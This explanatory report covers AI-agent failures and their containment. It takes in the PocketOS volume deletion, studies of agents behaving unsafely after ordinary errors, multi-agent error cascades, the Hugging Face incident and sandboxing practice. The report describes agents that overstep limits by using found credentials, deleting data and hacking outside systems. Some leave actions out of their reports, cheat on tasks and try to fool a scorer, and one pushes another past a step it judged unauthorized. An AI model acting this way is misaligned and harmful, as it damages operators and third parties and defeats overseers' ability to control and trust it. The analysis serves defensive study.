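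Railway has since changed the API so that all deletions can be undone for 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups. This would have protected PocketOS, which noticed the loss almost immediately, but it wouldn't protect a company that loses its database on a Friday afternoon and doesn't notice until Monday. The delay also covers only deletions made through Railway. Railway told another customer, docrocket-mad, who had deleted data with a command inside the database itself, that the safeguards from the PocketOS case didn't apply (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

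### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a text that he calls a written confession. According to this text, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, checked nothing first, and violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents the text as the agent "on the record", and many news reports quoted it.

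The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model generated it from its context, like any other output. That context presumably included the rules, the record of the deletion and an angry user's question, so an apology listing broken rules was a likely continuation. Another run might have given a different reason. Some of the apology's statements can be checked against the log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the call. The log can't confirm that the agent "guessed", because it records actions and not the computation that led to them.

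The confession may also overstate what the agent did wrong. The one system rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which change a project's code history, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Agents' reports can be wrong even about simple facts. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published a full log or results from rerunning the task from the same starting state. The agent might delete the volume every time or once in a thousand runs, so this case alone doesn't show that nondeterminism contributed to the deletion.

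### The Swedish television edit

A similar story from October 2026 has much weaker support. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

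TV4's position changed during the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its program director then denied that an agent acting on its own was responsible and blamed a failed backup. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

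The loss is well established. TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027, and editors have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived. Only anonymous sources say that an agent caused the loss, and TV4 denies it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* opens by stating as fact that an agent deleted the edit, and mentions the denial further down. TV4 commissioned the show and may prefer a less embarrassing explanation, but that isn't evidence that an agent was responsible. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the provider agree that an agent made the call. Until someone publishes a log or a named witness comes forward, the Swedish case is a much better example of a failed backup than of a failed agent.

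### Unsafe behavior after ordinary errors

The PocketOS deletion began with an ordinary obstacle, a credential that didn't match. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents respond to such obstacles with unsafe behavior. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file, and didn't try to mislead them. The test environment could simulate seven errors, including a missing file, a denied permission, a missing web page and a website that limits the number of requests.

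In this study, "meltdown" means unsafe or harmful behavior after such an error, including reading unrelated private files, changing access settings or writing to strangers. (Khanal and colleagues used the word to mean a high variety of tool calls.) The researchers tested four agent programs with eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, though not in every combination, and ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8.

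Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found one behavior of medium severity and none of high. In the pilot with Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained a meltdown, although this model reported its actions more honestly than most.

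The software around the model made a large difference. When a local file was missing, agents running GPT-5 sometimes contacted outsiders through a simulated email tool or prepared to do so. On the same tasks, the researchers counted 15 such behaviors in 18 runs with an agent program called HAL and one in 18 runs with OpenAI's Codex.

In one trial run, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website and then read every text file in the researcher's public code collections. One of these contained questions from an AI safety test, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

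The 64.9 percent rate applies only to runs with an error, and no one knows how often agents meet such errors in ordinary use. If 2 percent of the support agent's runs did, about 1.3 percent of all runs would contain a meltdown, or 130 a day at 10,000 runs a day. The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors. The missing web page accounted for more than half of the error runs with GPT-5, and many of the resulting behaviors were broad searches of public websites, which are much less serious than a deletion.

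A language model did the grading. Human experts agreed with its choice of behavior category 96.5 percent of the time, but a second model that checked 150 runs the first had marked as meltdowns agreed on only 82 percent of them. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what can happen in the real world. That is reasonable for the kinds of unsafe behavior, since they simulated only seven errors, one at a time, but not for how often it occurs.

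### Two weeks of attempts to break agents

Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access, storage and unrestricted use of system commands. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, and many tried to make them fail. The paper's eleven case studies include agents disclosing private data, wasting computing resources and running destructive commands.

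In the first case, someone who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its whole local mail setup. The owner had to reinstall everything by hand, and the email was still on the mail provider's server. The agent had asked for confirmation before the wipe, but from the person who wanted the email deleted rather than the owner, whose mail was at stake.

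The study doesn't estimate how often these failures happen, which the researchers say was not their aim. One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The agent software was early and had many bugs, and few companies would give an agent unrestricted use of system commands and invite twenty experts to attack it. The paper also describes attempts that failed because the agents refused.

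Text that an agent reads can also steer it. A model receives its instructions, the emails it opens and the pages it visits as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text that someone else wrote. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, but text can also steer an agent without any bad intent. The model that sent the false murder tip had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which contained a police form. Outside content that differs between runs can therefore change what the agent tries to do as well as the facts it has, and the operator doesn't control that content.

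### Bad permissions or bad models?

Many people who read Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, which sells access-control software, is quoted in ITPro calling the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" and not a problem of model hallucination. When sungkhum asked on a forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that customers who don't leave such a key in a random file should be fine.

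There are good reasons for this view. If the agent's token had allowed it to change only domains, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Railway prevented a repeat by changing its interface rather than the model. Large deletions also happen without agents. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

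Permissions explain only part of these cases. Crane answered his critics, "Didn't give it access, it found it." An ordinary deployment script uses the credential its author wrote into it and, if that fails, stops rather than searching other files for a better one. A forgotten token with broad powers is a security flaw in any company, but it is much more dangerous when a program on the same computer may look for it. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on all the credentials it can find, which may be far more than its operator meant to give it.

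The experiment by Jha and colleagues is better evidence because the agents had the same permissions with and without the simulated errors. Unsafe behavior occurred in most runs with the errors and almost never without them. The permissions made the behavior possible, but they can't explain the difference.

The false police tip required no special permission, since anyone can fill in a public form. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in anywhere, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't expressly forbidden submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions will always have gaps like this one, and what happens in them depends on how the model behaves.

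Expected loss depends on both the blast radius, which the critics are talking about, and the chance of a wrong action, which Crane is talking about. It is usually better to start by reducing the blast radius, because that is faster and easier to verify. However, the agent must keep the access its task requires. A support agent that pays refunds of up to $500 can lose up to $500 in any run, even with perfectly chosen permissions. To reduce that loss further, the company needs an agent that makes fewer mistakes or a check before each refund is paid.

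## How errors spread between agents and systems

A support agent that can only write notes seems to have a small blast radius. But if other agents read the notes and act on them, one wrong note can do as much damage as their permissions allow. The cascade from the first section, which began with a mistaken fraud note, could unfold like this:

1. The support agent sees that a customer has claimed for two lost parcels this year and writes in her record, "Repeat claims, possible fraud". The courier really did lose both parcels.
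2. The billing agent reads the note the next time it processes her account, but never sees the courier's reports. It freezes the account and writes, "Frozen for suspected fraud".
3. The order agent reads that entry, cancels her open orders and writes, "Orders canceled after fraud finding".
4. The customer complains. The support agent opens her record, finds entries from three agents that all point to fraud, and rejects the complaint.

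The agents now treat possible fraud as established, although nobody has found any evidence of it. Each agent restated the claim fluently and with less doubt than the one before, and the support agent then took two restatements of its own note as confirmation. Tests of single agents would probably miss this problem, because the billing agent may be right to freeze an account marked as possible fraud.

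### The channels between agents

Many of these failures start with handoffs in free text, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that researchers at Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. In one of its examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot's message to the booking agent is accurate but omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither the contractor nor the chatbot wrote anything false, but the booking agent guessed the missing details instead of asking for them.

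Shared memory and files can preserve an error long after the agent that made it has moved on to other work. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name described it as an export of 93 addresses. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each agent lost more than eight hours of working time.

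Errors also spread through shared code. If a coding agent writes a function that swaps days and months, every agent that uses the function gets wrong dates, including agents that never exchange a message with the first. Agents increasingly use tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that supply tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. Hostile instructions can also spread through shared text. One risk assessment counted 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though it is unclear how many worked.

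An agent can also mislead other agents without sending them a message. Suppose the support agent wrongly marks 200 broken headphones as returned to stock. The purchasing agent reads the inflated stock count and orders no more, and the pricing agent cuts the price to clear the apparent surplus.

Agents can also destabilize a system when all their data is correct. In another of the framework's examples, thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer on the same day. The insurer raises its price in response, and they all leave for the next one. Each agent makes a sensible choice, but the market swings back and forth. In GovSim, a simulation of shared fisheries and pastures, models with neutral instructions quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

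### A simple spreading model

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The same arithmetic works for errors. If each wrong output reaches k agents, and each of them accepts it with probability q and produces a wrong output of its own, then

R = k × q

The first error causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

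1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The table shows the result when each output reaches three agents.

| Chance of acceptance, q | R | Expected number of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Can grow until the network ends |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 quadruples the number of wrong outputs, so a model update that makes agents only slightly more trusting could cause much more damage. A company whose agents make ten original errors a day would have 100 wrong outputs a day instead of 25, even if each agent makes mistakes by itself no more often than before.

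How far an error spreads can differ greatly from the average. At q = 0.3, all three readers reject about 34 percent of errors, while a few errors spread very widely, so the total has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 25. Even at q = 0.4, about 56 percent of errors die out. This is one way nondeterminism does matter for systemic risk. A company could plant a false note in a test, watch it disappear, and conclude that its system is safe, when the same note could spread through most of the network on another run.

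The model leaves out several things that affect real agents:

- **Repetition.** It treats q as constant, but the support agent in the fraud example accepted the claim because it appeared three times.
- **Shared models.** Readers that run on the same model may all accept the same false note or all reject it, which makes the totals even more uneven.
- **Lasting records.** A message may have three readers, but an entry that three agents read every day for ten days has 30. R then stays below 1 only if fewer than one reader in 30 accepts the error.
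- **Overlap.** In a small network, an error soon reaches agents that already have it, so growth slows down.
- **Corrections.** These can spread too, and an agent may drop a false belief when it reads one. In the AI Village, they had little effect for days.

The model also counts a wrong word and a frozen account alike, so it can't replace a calculation of expected loss.

### Network shape

How far an error spreads depends on more than the number of links between agents. Suppose ten agents work together, and each link passes an error on with probability 0.3. They could form a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next; a star, where a coordinator exchanges work with the other nine; or a full network, where every agent reads every other agent's output.

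| Arrangement | Links | Where the error starts | Agents affected on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | First agent | 1.4 |
| Star | 9 | One of the workers | 2.0 |
| Star | 9 | Coordinator | 3.7 |
| Full network | 45 | Any agent | 9.1 |

The chain and the star have the same number of links, but in the star an error by the coordinator reaches every worker directly. A company that uses a star should therefore direct most of its checking at the coordinator. The full network does very badly in this calculation, partly because the calculation leaves out the extra chances agents have to notice a mistake. Whether those chances help depends on how well agents check each other.

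### How well agents check each other

The evidence on peer checking is mostly discouraging. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A critic may be less likely to question a plan that was executed well.

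Discussion between agents can make errors worse, because models are trained to be agreeable and tend to move toward the majority view. In one debate experiment that the framework cites, adding one persuasive agent arguing for a false answer cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of games, though the game is roughly even for competent human players. Both tests involve deliberate deception, so they probably overstate how easily an honest mistake would spread, although a model that is wrong can also write very persuasively.

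Adding agents can reduce errors if they work separately. Suppose three agents judge a refund claim and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. With five agents, the figure falls to 0.9 percent. But if the second and third of three agents can see the first one's answer, and each copies it half the time, the majority is wrong 8.2 percent of the time. The company then pays for three agents but gets only slightly better accuracy than it would from one.

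Voting among agents, like averaging o4-mini's answers, reduces random errors but not shared ones, and it makes errors more likely on claims that most agents get wrong. If three agents each have an independent 60 percent chance of error on a hard claim, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend blind voting, in which each agent answers before it sees the others' answers. When agents have to discuss a case, the researchers suggest adding an agent that argues against the majority, shortening the record of the discussion, or prompting each agent to reconsider its position.

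### From MAST to the Australian framework

Researchers began to classify these failures systematically in 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al.) introduced MAST, a taxonomy that sorts them into three groups: flaws in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. About a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information, drifting from the task or failing to ask for clarification. This share doesn't show how often multi-agent systems fail. Because the systems studied ran on models from 2025 or earlier, MAST is now more useful as a checklist than as a source of current figures.

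Barrak's later study found that the first step matters most. The Australian framework, published on August 10, 2026, added the question of who can prevent a failure. It distinguishes three settings by how much the agents are under common control.

| Setting | Example at the refund desk | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One organization controls every agent | The company's support, billing and order agents | Finding errors that arise between agents when each passes its own tests |
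| Several organizations follow shared rules | The company's agent settles claims with the courier's agent | Agreeing on what words mean, and tracing an error across two sets of logs |
| Open environment | A customer's own agent files the claim | Knowing whose agent it is and whether to trust it |

The framework separates risk factors, which make a failure more likely, from the failures themselves. The risk factors it lists for cascades within one company are free-text handoffs, agents that share a model, and not checking the final result against the original task. It also describes two failures that can start without any single wrong output. In false consensus, agents talk each other into a wrong conclusion. In shared-understanding drift, they gradually change what a term or a task means, even though each step is valid given what they have read.

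When agents from different organizations interact, new kinds of failure appear because the agents serve different interests. For example, pricing agents can settle on high prices without exchanging messages. A company can't fix such problems by itself, and it can't always tell whether its systems are dealing with outside agents. If customers start using agents to file claims, a refund desk designed for people will be dealing with agents even though the company has changed nothing.

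The framework is more useful as an overview than as evidence. It lists dozens of controls but by design prescribes none, and it includes few measurements of how well they work. It also misreports one result. Kim and colleagues found 60 percent agreement on wrong answers in their smaller data set, but the framework applies that figure to more than 350 models.

The researchers also consulted companies and found that few had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business in mid-2026. When one agent did hand a case to another, it usually passed on the entire original context, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Long cascades between business agents therefore seem more of a future risk than a common problem today.

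### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents influencing each other occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software. The models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board, shared discoveries and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

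OpenAI let investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that more than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message.

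The agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's customer data was not affected, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A mistaken belief drove much of the activity. Most agents had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating, but some had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. This warning circulated on the board. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The scorer OpenAI used didn't make this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The belief spread like the "fraud finding" at the refund desk, though here several agents could have reached it independently by reading the same paper.

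Agents also passed on goals. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent paused because it had concluded in its reasoning that the next step was unauthorized. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected information and access for what they called the "swarm". Coordination was far from perfect, and in one message an agent complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

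Random variation alone can't explain why 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. If each agent had an independent 1 percent chance of joining, about 12 would have done so. Either each agent must have had a strong tendency of its own to join or the agents must have influenced each other, and there is evidence for both.

The shared tendency appears in the history of the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Agents had used message boards since May. OpenAI cleared one in early July, before it understood the board's significance, and another appeared within days. The agents also faced the same kind of obstacle, tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks discussed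 on the board.

The order of events shows that the agents influenced each other. One agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using it. They couldn't all have done so that quickly if each had needed to discover it independently. Chance may have determined which agent posted first or made a particular discovery, but nobody has published reruns that would show how often the same situation leads to an attack.

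The incident combined a common cause with a cascade, and separating the two would require a comparison group of agents that had no board. It also shows that agents may be linked in ways their operator didn't design. OpenAI intended the 1,200 agents in its test to be separate, which means a k of zero in the spreading model, but the board raised k to hundreds.

The outside investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI and worked mainly with about 1,300 transcripts that the company provided, nearly all from July 7 to 13. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report. The agents had also been assigned to hack, on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution, so the case is weak evidence of how often refund agents would work together.

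### Limiting the spread

**Structured handoffs** pass information between agents in a form with fixed fields instead of a paragraph. If the travel request has a field for the departure airport and it is empty, the booking agent has to ask. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most effective measures, and engineers at GitHub likewise blame handoff failures on "missing structure, not model capability". But a form catches missing information much better than false information. An entry of "fraud: yes" is complete and correctly formatted even when the customer is innocent, so the form also needs fields for the source of the claim and whether anyone has checked it. Even a simple field can mislead between companies, because "delivered" may mean handed to the customer at one and left at the depot at another.

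**Independent verification.** A check is most useful when it uses the original evidence. A second agent that reads only the support agent's summary can judge whether it sounds plausible, but must open the courier's reports to find out that the parcels were lost. Independence makes a large difference in the spreading model. At R = 0.9, one error leads to an average of ten wrong outputs. If a check stops a random half of all wrong outputs before anyone reads them, R falls to 0.45 and the average to 1.8. If the checker instead always catches half of the error types and always misses the rest, perhaps because it runs on the same model as the agents it checks, the average is 5.5. It also helps to check the final result against the customer's request, because agents can each complete their own step and still fail the task.

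**Fewer links.** With q = 0.3, reducing the number of readers of each output from three to two lowers the expected total from 10 to 2.5. The easiest links to remove are those that save little work. The order agent may need the fact that an account is frozen, but not the support agent's guess about why. For simple tasks, a fixed sequence of steps may be enough, without several autonomous agents. But links also carry corrections and useful discoveries, so removing them can block those too. And as the Hugging Face incident showed, removing a link from the design may not stop agents from creating another.

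**Agent identifiers.** Each running agent can have its own identifier, tied to a person or company responsible for it, and the software can attach it to every entry the agent writes. If entries also list the entries they rely on, the support agent's software could trace all three fraud notes to one source and count them as one. Once someone finds the error, the company can find every decision that depended on it. An identifier for a model or a type of agent is too coarse, because thousands of copies would share it.

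An identifier shows who wrote a message, not whether the message is true. Identifiers are also much harder to provide in an open environment, where one person can run many agents that appear to agree independently. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of almost 90 each. Technical standards for verifiable identities exist, but Reid and colleagues point out that no widely trusted body issues these identities to agents, and that there is no reliable way to tell everyone when one has been withdrawn.

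Agents built on different models may pass their tests separately and still fail as a group, so the company has to test the combination it will use. It can plant known errors in an isolated copy of the system and count how many agents accept each one. Suppose 100 planted errors cause 90 new ones in the next step. R is then about 0.9, but if acceptances are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.06. Because that interval includes 1, the company can't tell whether errors would die out or spread through the whole network. With 1,000 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.95. Changing any one agent's model can change q, so the company has to repeat the test after each change.

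Using different models may lower the chance that every agent accepts the same error, but doesn't eliminate it. The AI Village had agents from several companies, and they still spent days looking for the same nonexistent list. Testing with different models is even harder when some of the agents belong to someone else. The refund company can't copy the courier's agent into its test system, so it has to either arrange a shared test with the courier or build a stand-in. A stand-in tests the company's agents only against behavior its engineers thought of, and the courier's agent may behave differently.

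## Limiting what an agent can reach

A company can write "never refund more than $500" in its support agent's prompt, or it can program its payment system to reject larger refunds. The prompt instruction changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which makes a $5,000 refund rarer but not impossible, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The payment system enforces the limit by returning an error for any refund request above $500, whatever the model outputs.

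If the payment system enforces a $500 refund limit, an engineer can check it by requesting a refund of $501. Confirming that an agent rarely breaks an instruction to stay within that limit takes a huge number of test runs without a failure. The enforced limit matters most when errors coincide. If a faulty update leads all 10,000 copies of the agent to ignore the instruction and attempt a $5,000 refund on the same morning, the payment system still rejects every request.

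*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The model's developer could have made this mistake less likely with better training. The other safeguards don't depend on the model understanding the request, as training does: the company that deployed the assistant could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have withheld the authority to buy anything, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

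Training and instructions can still achieve a lot. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, reports that in one test, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But in an internal exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude harmful instructions, and Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking unapproved connections would have prevented the leak in every run, without relying on the run-to-run variation that prevented it once.

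An enforced limit works only if someone builds and configures it correctly. If an engineer mistakenly sets a payment limit to 5000 instead of 500, every copy of the agent can overpay, so a faulty limit is a common-cause failure. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while a network filter it had built itself did not.

### Layers of isolation

No single mechanism covers files, networks and credentials, so operators combine several.

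**Process and file isolation.** The lightest layer uses the operating system to restrict the commands an agent runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands and any programs they start can then change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. They can still damage the project. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can also read most of the computer by default, including files with passwords, but the user can list files to protect. Such a rule could have hidden the token that the agent found in the PocketOS case. The sandbox adds little delay, but some tools don't work inside it.

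**Containers.** A container gives a program its own file system and hides the rest of the computer from it. It usually shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. When Claude runs code for users of the claude.ai website, Anthropic adds gVisor, software that stands between the program and the kernel. The container runs on Anthropic's servers and disappears with its files at the end of the session. The agent's mistakes can't affect the user's computer, but the agent also can't work on files there or build on results from earlier sessions.

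**Lightweight virtual machines.** A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which makes it harder to escape than a container. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in one. The code can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and Cowork can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. A full virtual machine takes longer to start than a container, although Docker advertises that its lightweight version starts "in seconds". At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only the code inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine.

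A network allow-list lets an agent connect only to named addresses. It can stop the agent from sending data to any other address, even after the model has read a planted instruction. But it doesn't limit what the service at a listed address can do with the data. Anthropic learned that data could leave Cowork through an address the product needs to function. The company now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, and a filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Allow-lists also hinder ordinary work, because someone has to approve each new address. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs can't connect even to an approved address, because they don't send their traffic through the sandbox's filter.

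Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent needs limits on both file and network access. Without network limits, it could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it could alter the computer in ways that restore its network access.

**Separate test and production environments.** Companies have long kept a test environment apart from the production environment, which serves real customers. If an agent deletes a test database, the company may lose an hour's work. The separation fails if the agent can find a production credential while working in the test environment, as happened at PocketOS. It also can't cover all of an agent's work, because the support agent eventually has to pay real refunds, and the invented claims used in testing won't include every oddity of real ones.

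**Short-lived credentials.** A credential can expire after one task and permit only what that task requires. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token for a single session, while the user's own credentials stay outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. When Claude Code runs on the web, it never holds the user's real GitHub credential. A separate program checks that the agent is changing the right branch of the code, then adds the credential to the request. An agent can still misuse a token while it is valid, for example by refunding the wrong order. A company that uses such tokens also has to run a service that issues them, and if this service fails, all the company's agents stop.

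### Least privilege for the support agent

Suppose the refund company has 100,000 customers and $5 million in its payment account. At first, the support agent uses a manager's login, which can read, change, delete and export every record and refund any amount. The engineers then replace the login with a new token for each claim. The token lets the agent read the record of the customer who filed the claim and refund the order in the claim once, up to $500. The agent can't change the record or export records in bulk. The table assumes that a deleted record costs the company $200 and a disclosed one $50.

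| Worst outcome of one run | Manager's login | Token for one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | $20 million | $0 |
| Disclosed records | $5 million | $50 |
| Wrong refunds | $5 million | $500 |
| Total | $30 million | $550 |

The largest possible loss from one run falls by a factor of about 55,000, with the same model and the same prompt.

This result depends on the details of the setup. If the token allowed refunds of up to $500 but didn't limit the agent to one, the agent could refund the same order twenty times and lose $10,000. The system must also take the customer's identity from her login. If it accepts any customer number the model writes, one wrong digit can open another customer's record. And if the agent can write notes that a billing agent acts on, the loss can exceed $550, because the first agent can then indirectly use the billing agent's permissions.

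A limit per run doesn't protect the company from many bad runs. If all 10,000 runs in a day went as badly as possible, they would cost $5.5 million, so the company also needs a cap on how often the agent can act.

The narrower token makes the agent less useful. If 3 percent of claims are for more than $500, 300 customers a day have to wait for a human. The agent also can't help someone whose present was ordered from another person's account. Refused requests can also lead to unsafe behavior. The agents tested by Jha and colleagues behaved unsafely after ordinary errors, including denied permissions. An error message that directs the agent to pass the case to a human at least gives it a permitted next step.

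Companies are also tempted to widen access as models improve. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. The company has to recalculate the $550 in the table whenever someone changes the permissions.

### Sandboxes in current coding agents

Coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user unless something restricts them, as NVIDIA points out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, document the following settings for sandboxes on the user's computer.

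| Agent | On by default? | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | Blocked until the user approves an address |
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Zed | Yes | Project folders, except the folder with the code's history | Off |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands that the agent runs on the command line. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually with the user's approval. Administrators can turn off both exceptions, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so. Anthropic warns that sandboxing is "not a complete isolation boundary".

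OpenAI (2026) has published the Codex configuration its own staff use. Administrators require everyone to keep the sandbox on. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return stored copies of pages, which reduces the risk from instructions planted on live sites but may give the agent outdated information. OpenAI's documentation also explains how users can stop the agent from reading chosen files, such as those containing passwords.

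The published figures on sandboxing measure convenience rather than accidents prevented. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents in its coding tool stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of their remaining requests are for internet access. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the company chose this design over very detailed lists of permitted commands.

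Fewer approval prompts could make users more careful with the ones that remain. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. But users would still refuse about seven of every 100 prompts. If the sandbox eliminates 84 typical prompts out of those 100, the agent will carry out about six actions inside it that users would have refused. That is acceptable if those actions can at worst damage a project folder that has a backup.

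The programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's engineering article as an exception.

### The 2026 disclosures

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that models had reached real systems during tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The causes differed:

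- In Anthropic's tests and the Kimi K3 test, the environment had an internet connection that nobody had intended.
- In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw.
- The UK institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and the model then took unauthorized actions.
- Meta said that its model had breached another company's systems, but TechTarget doesn't give a specific cause.

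The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company noticed the connection until a review in late July. The review initially found three incidents, which came from six of the 141,006 runs it covered. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

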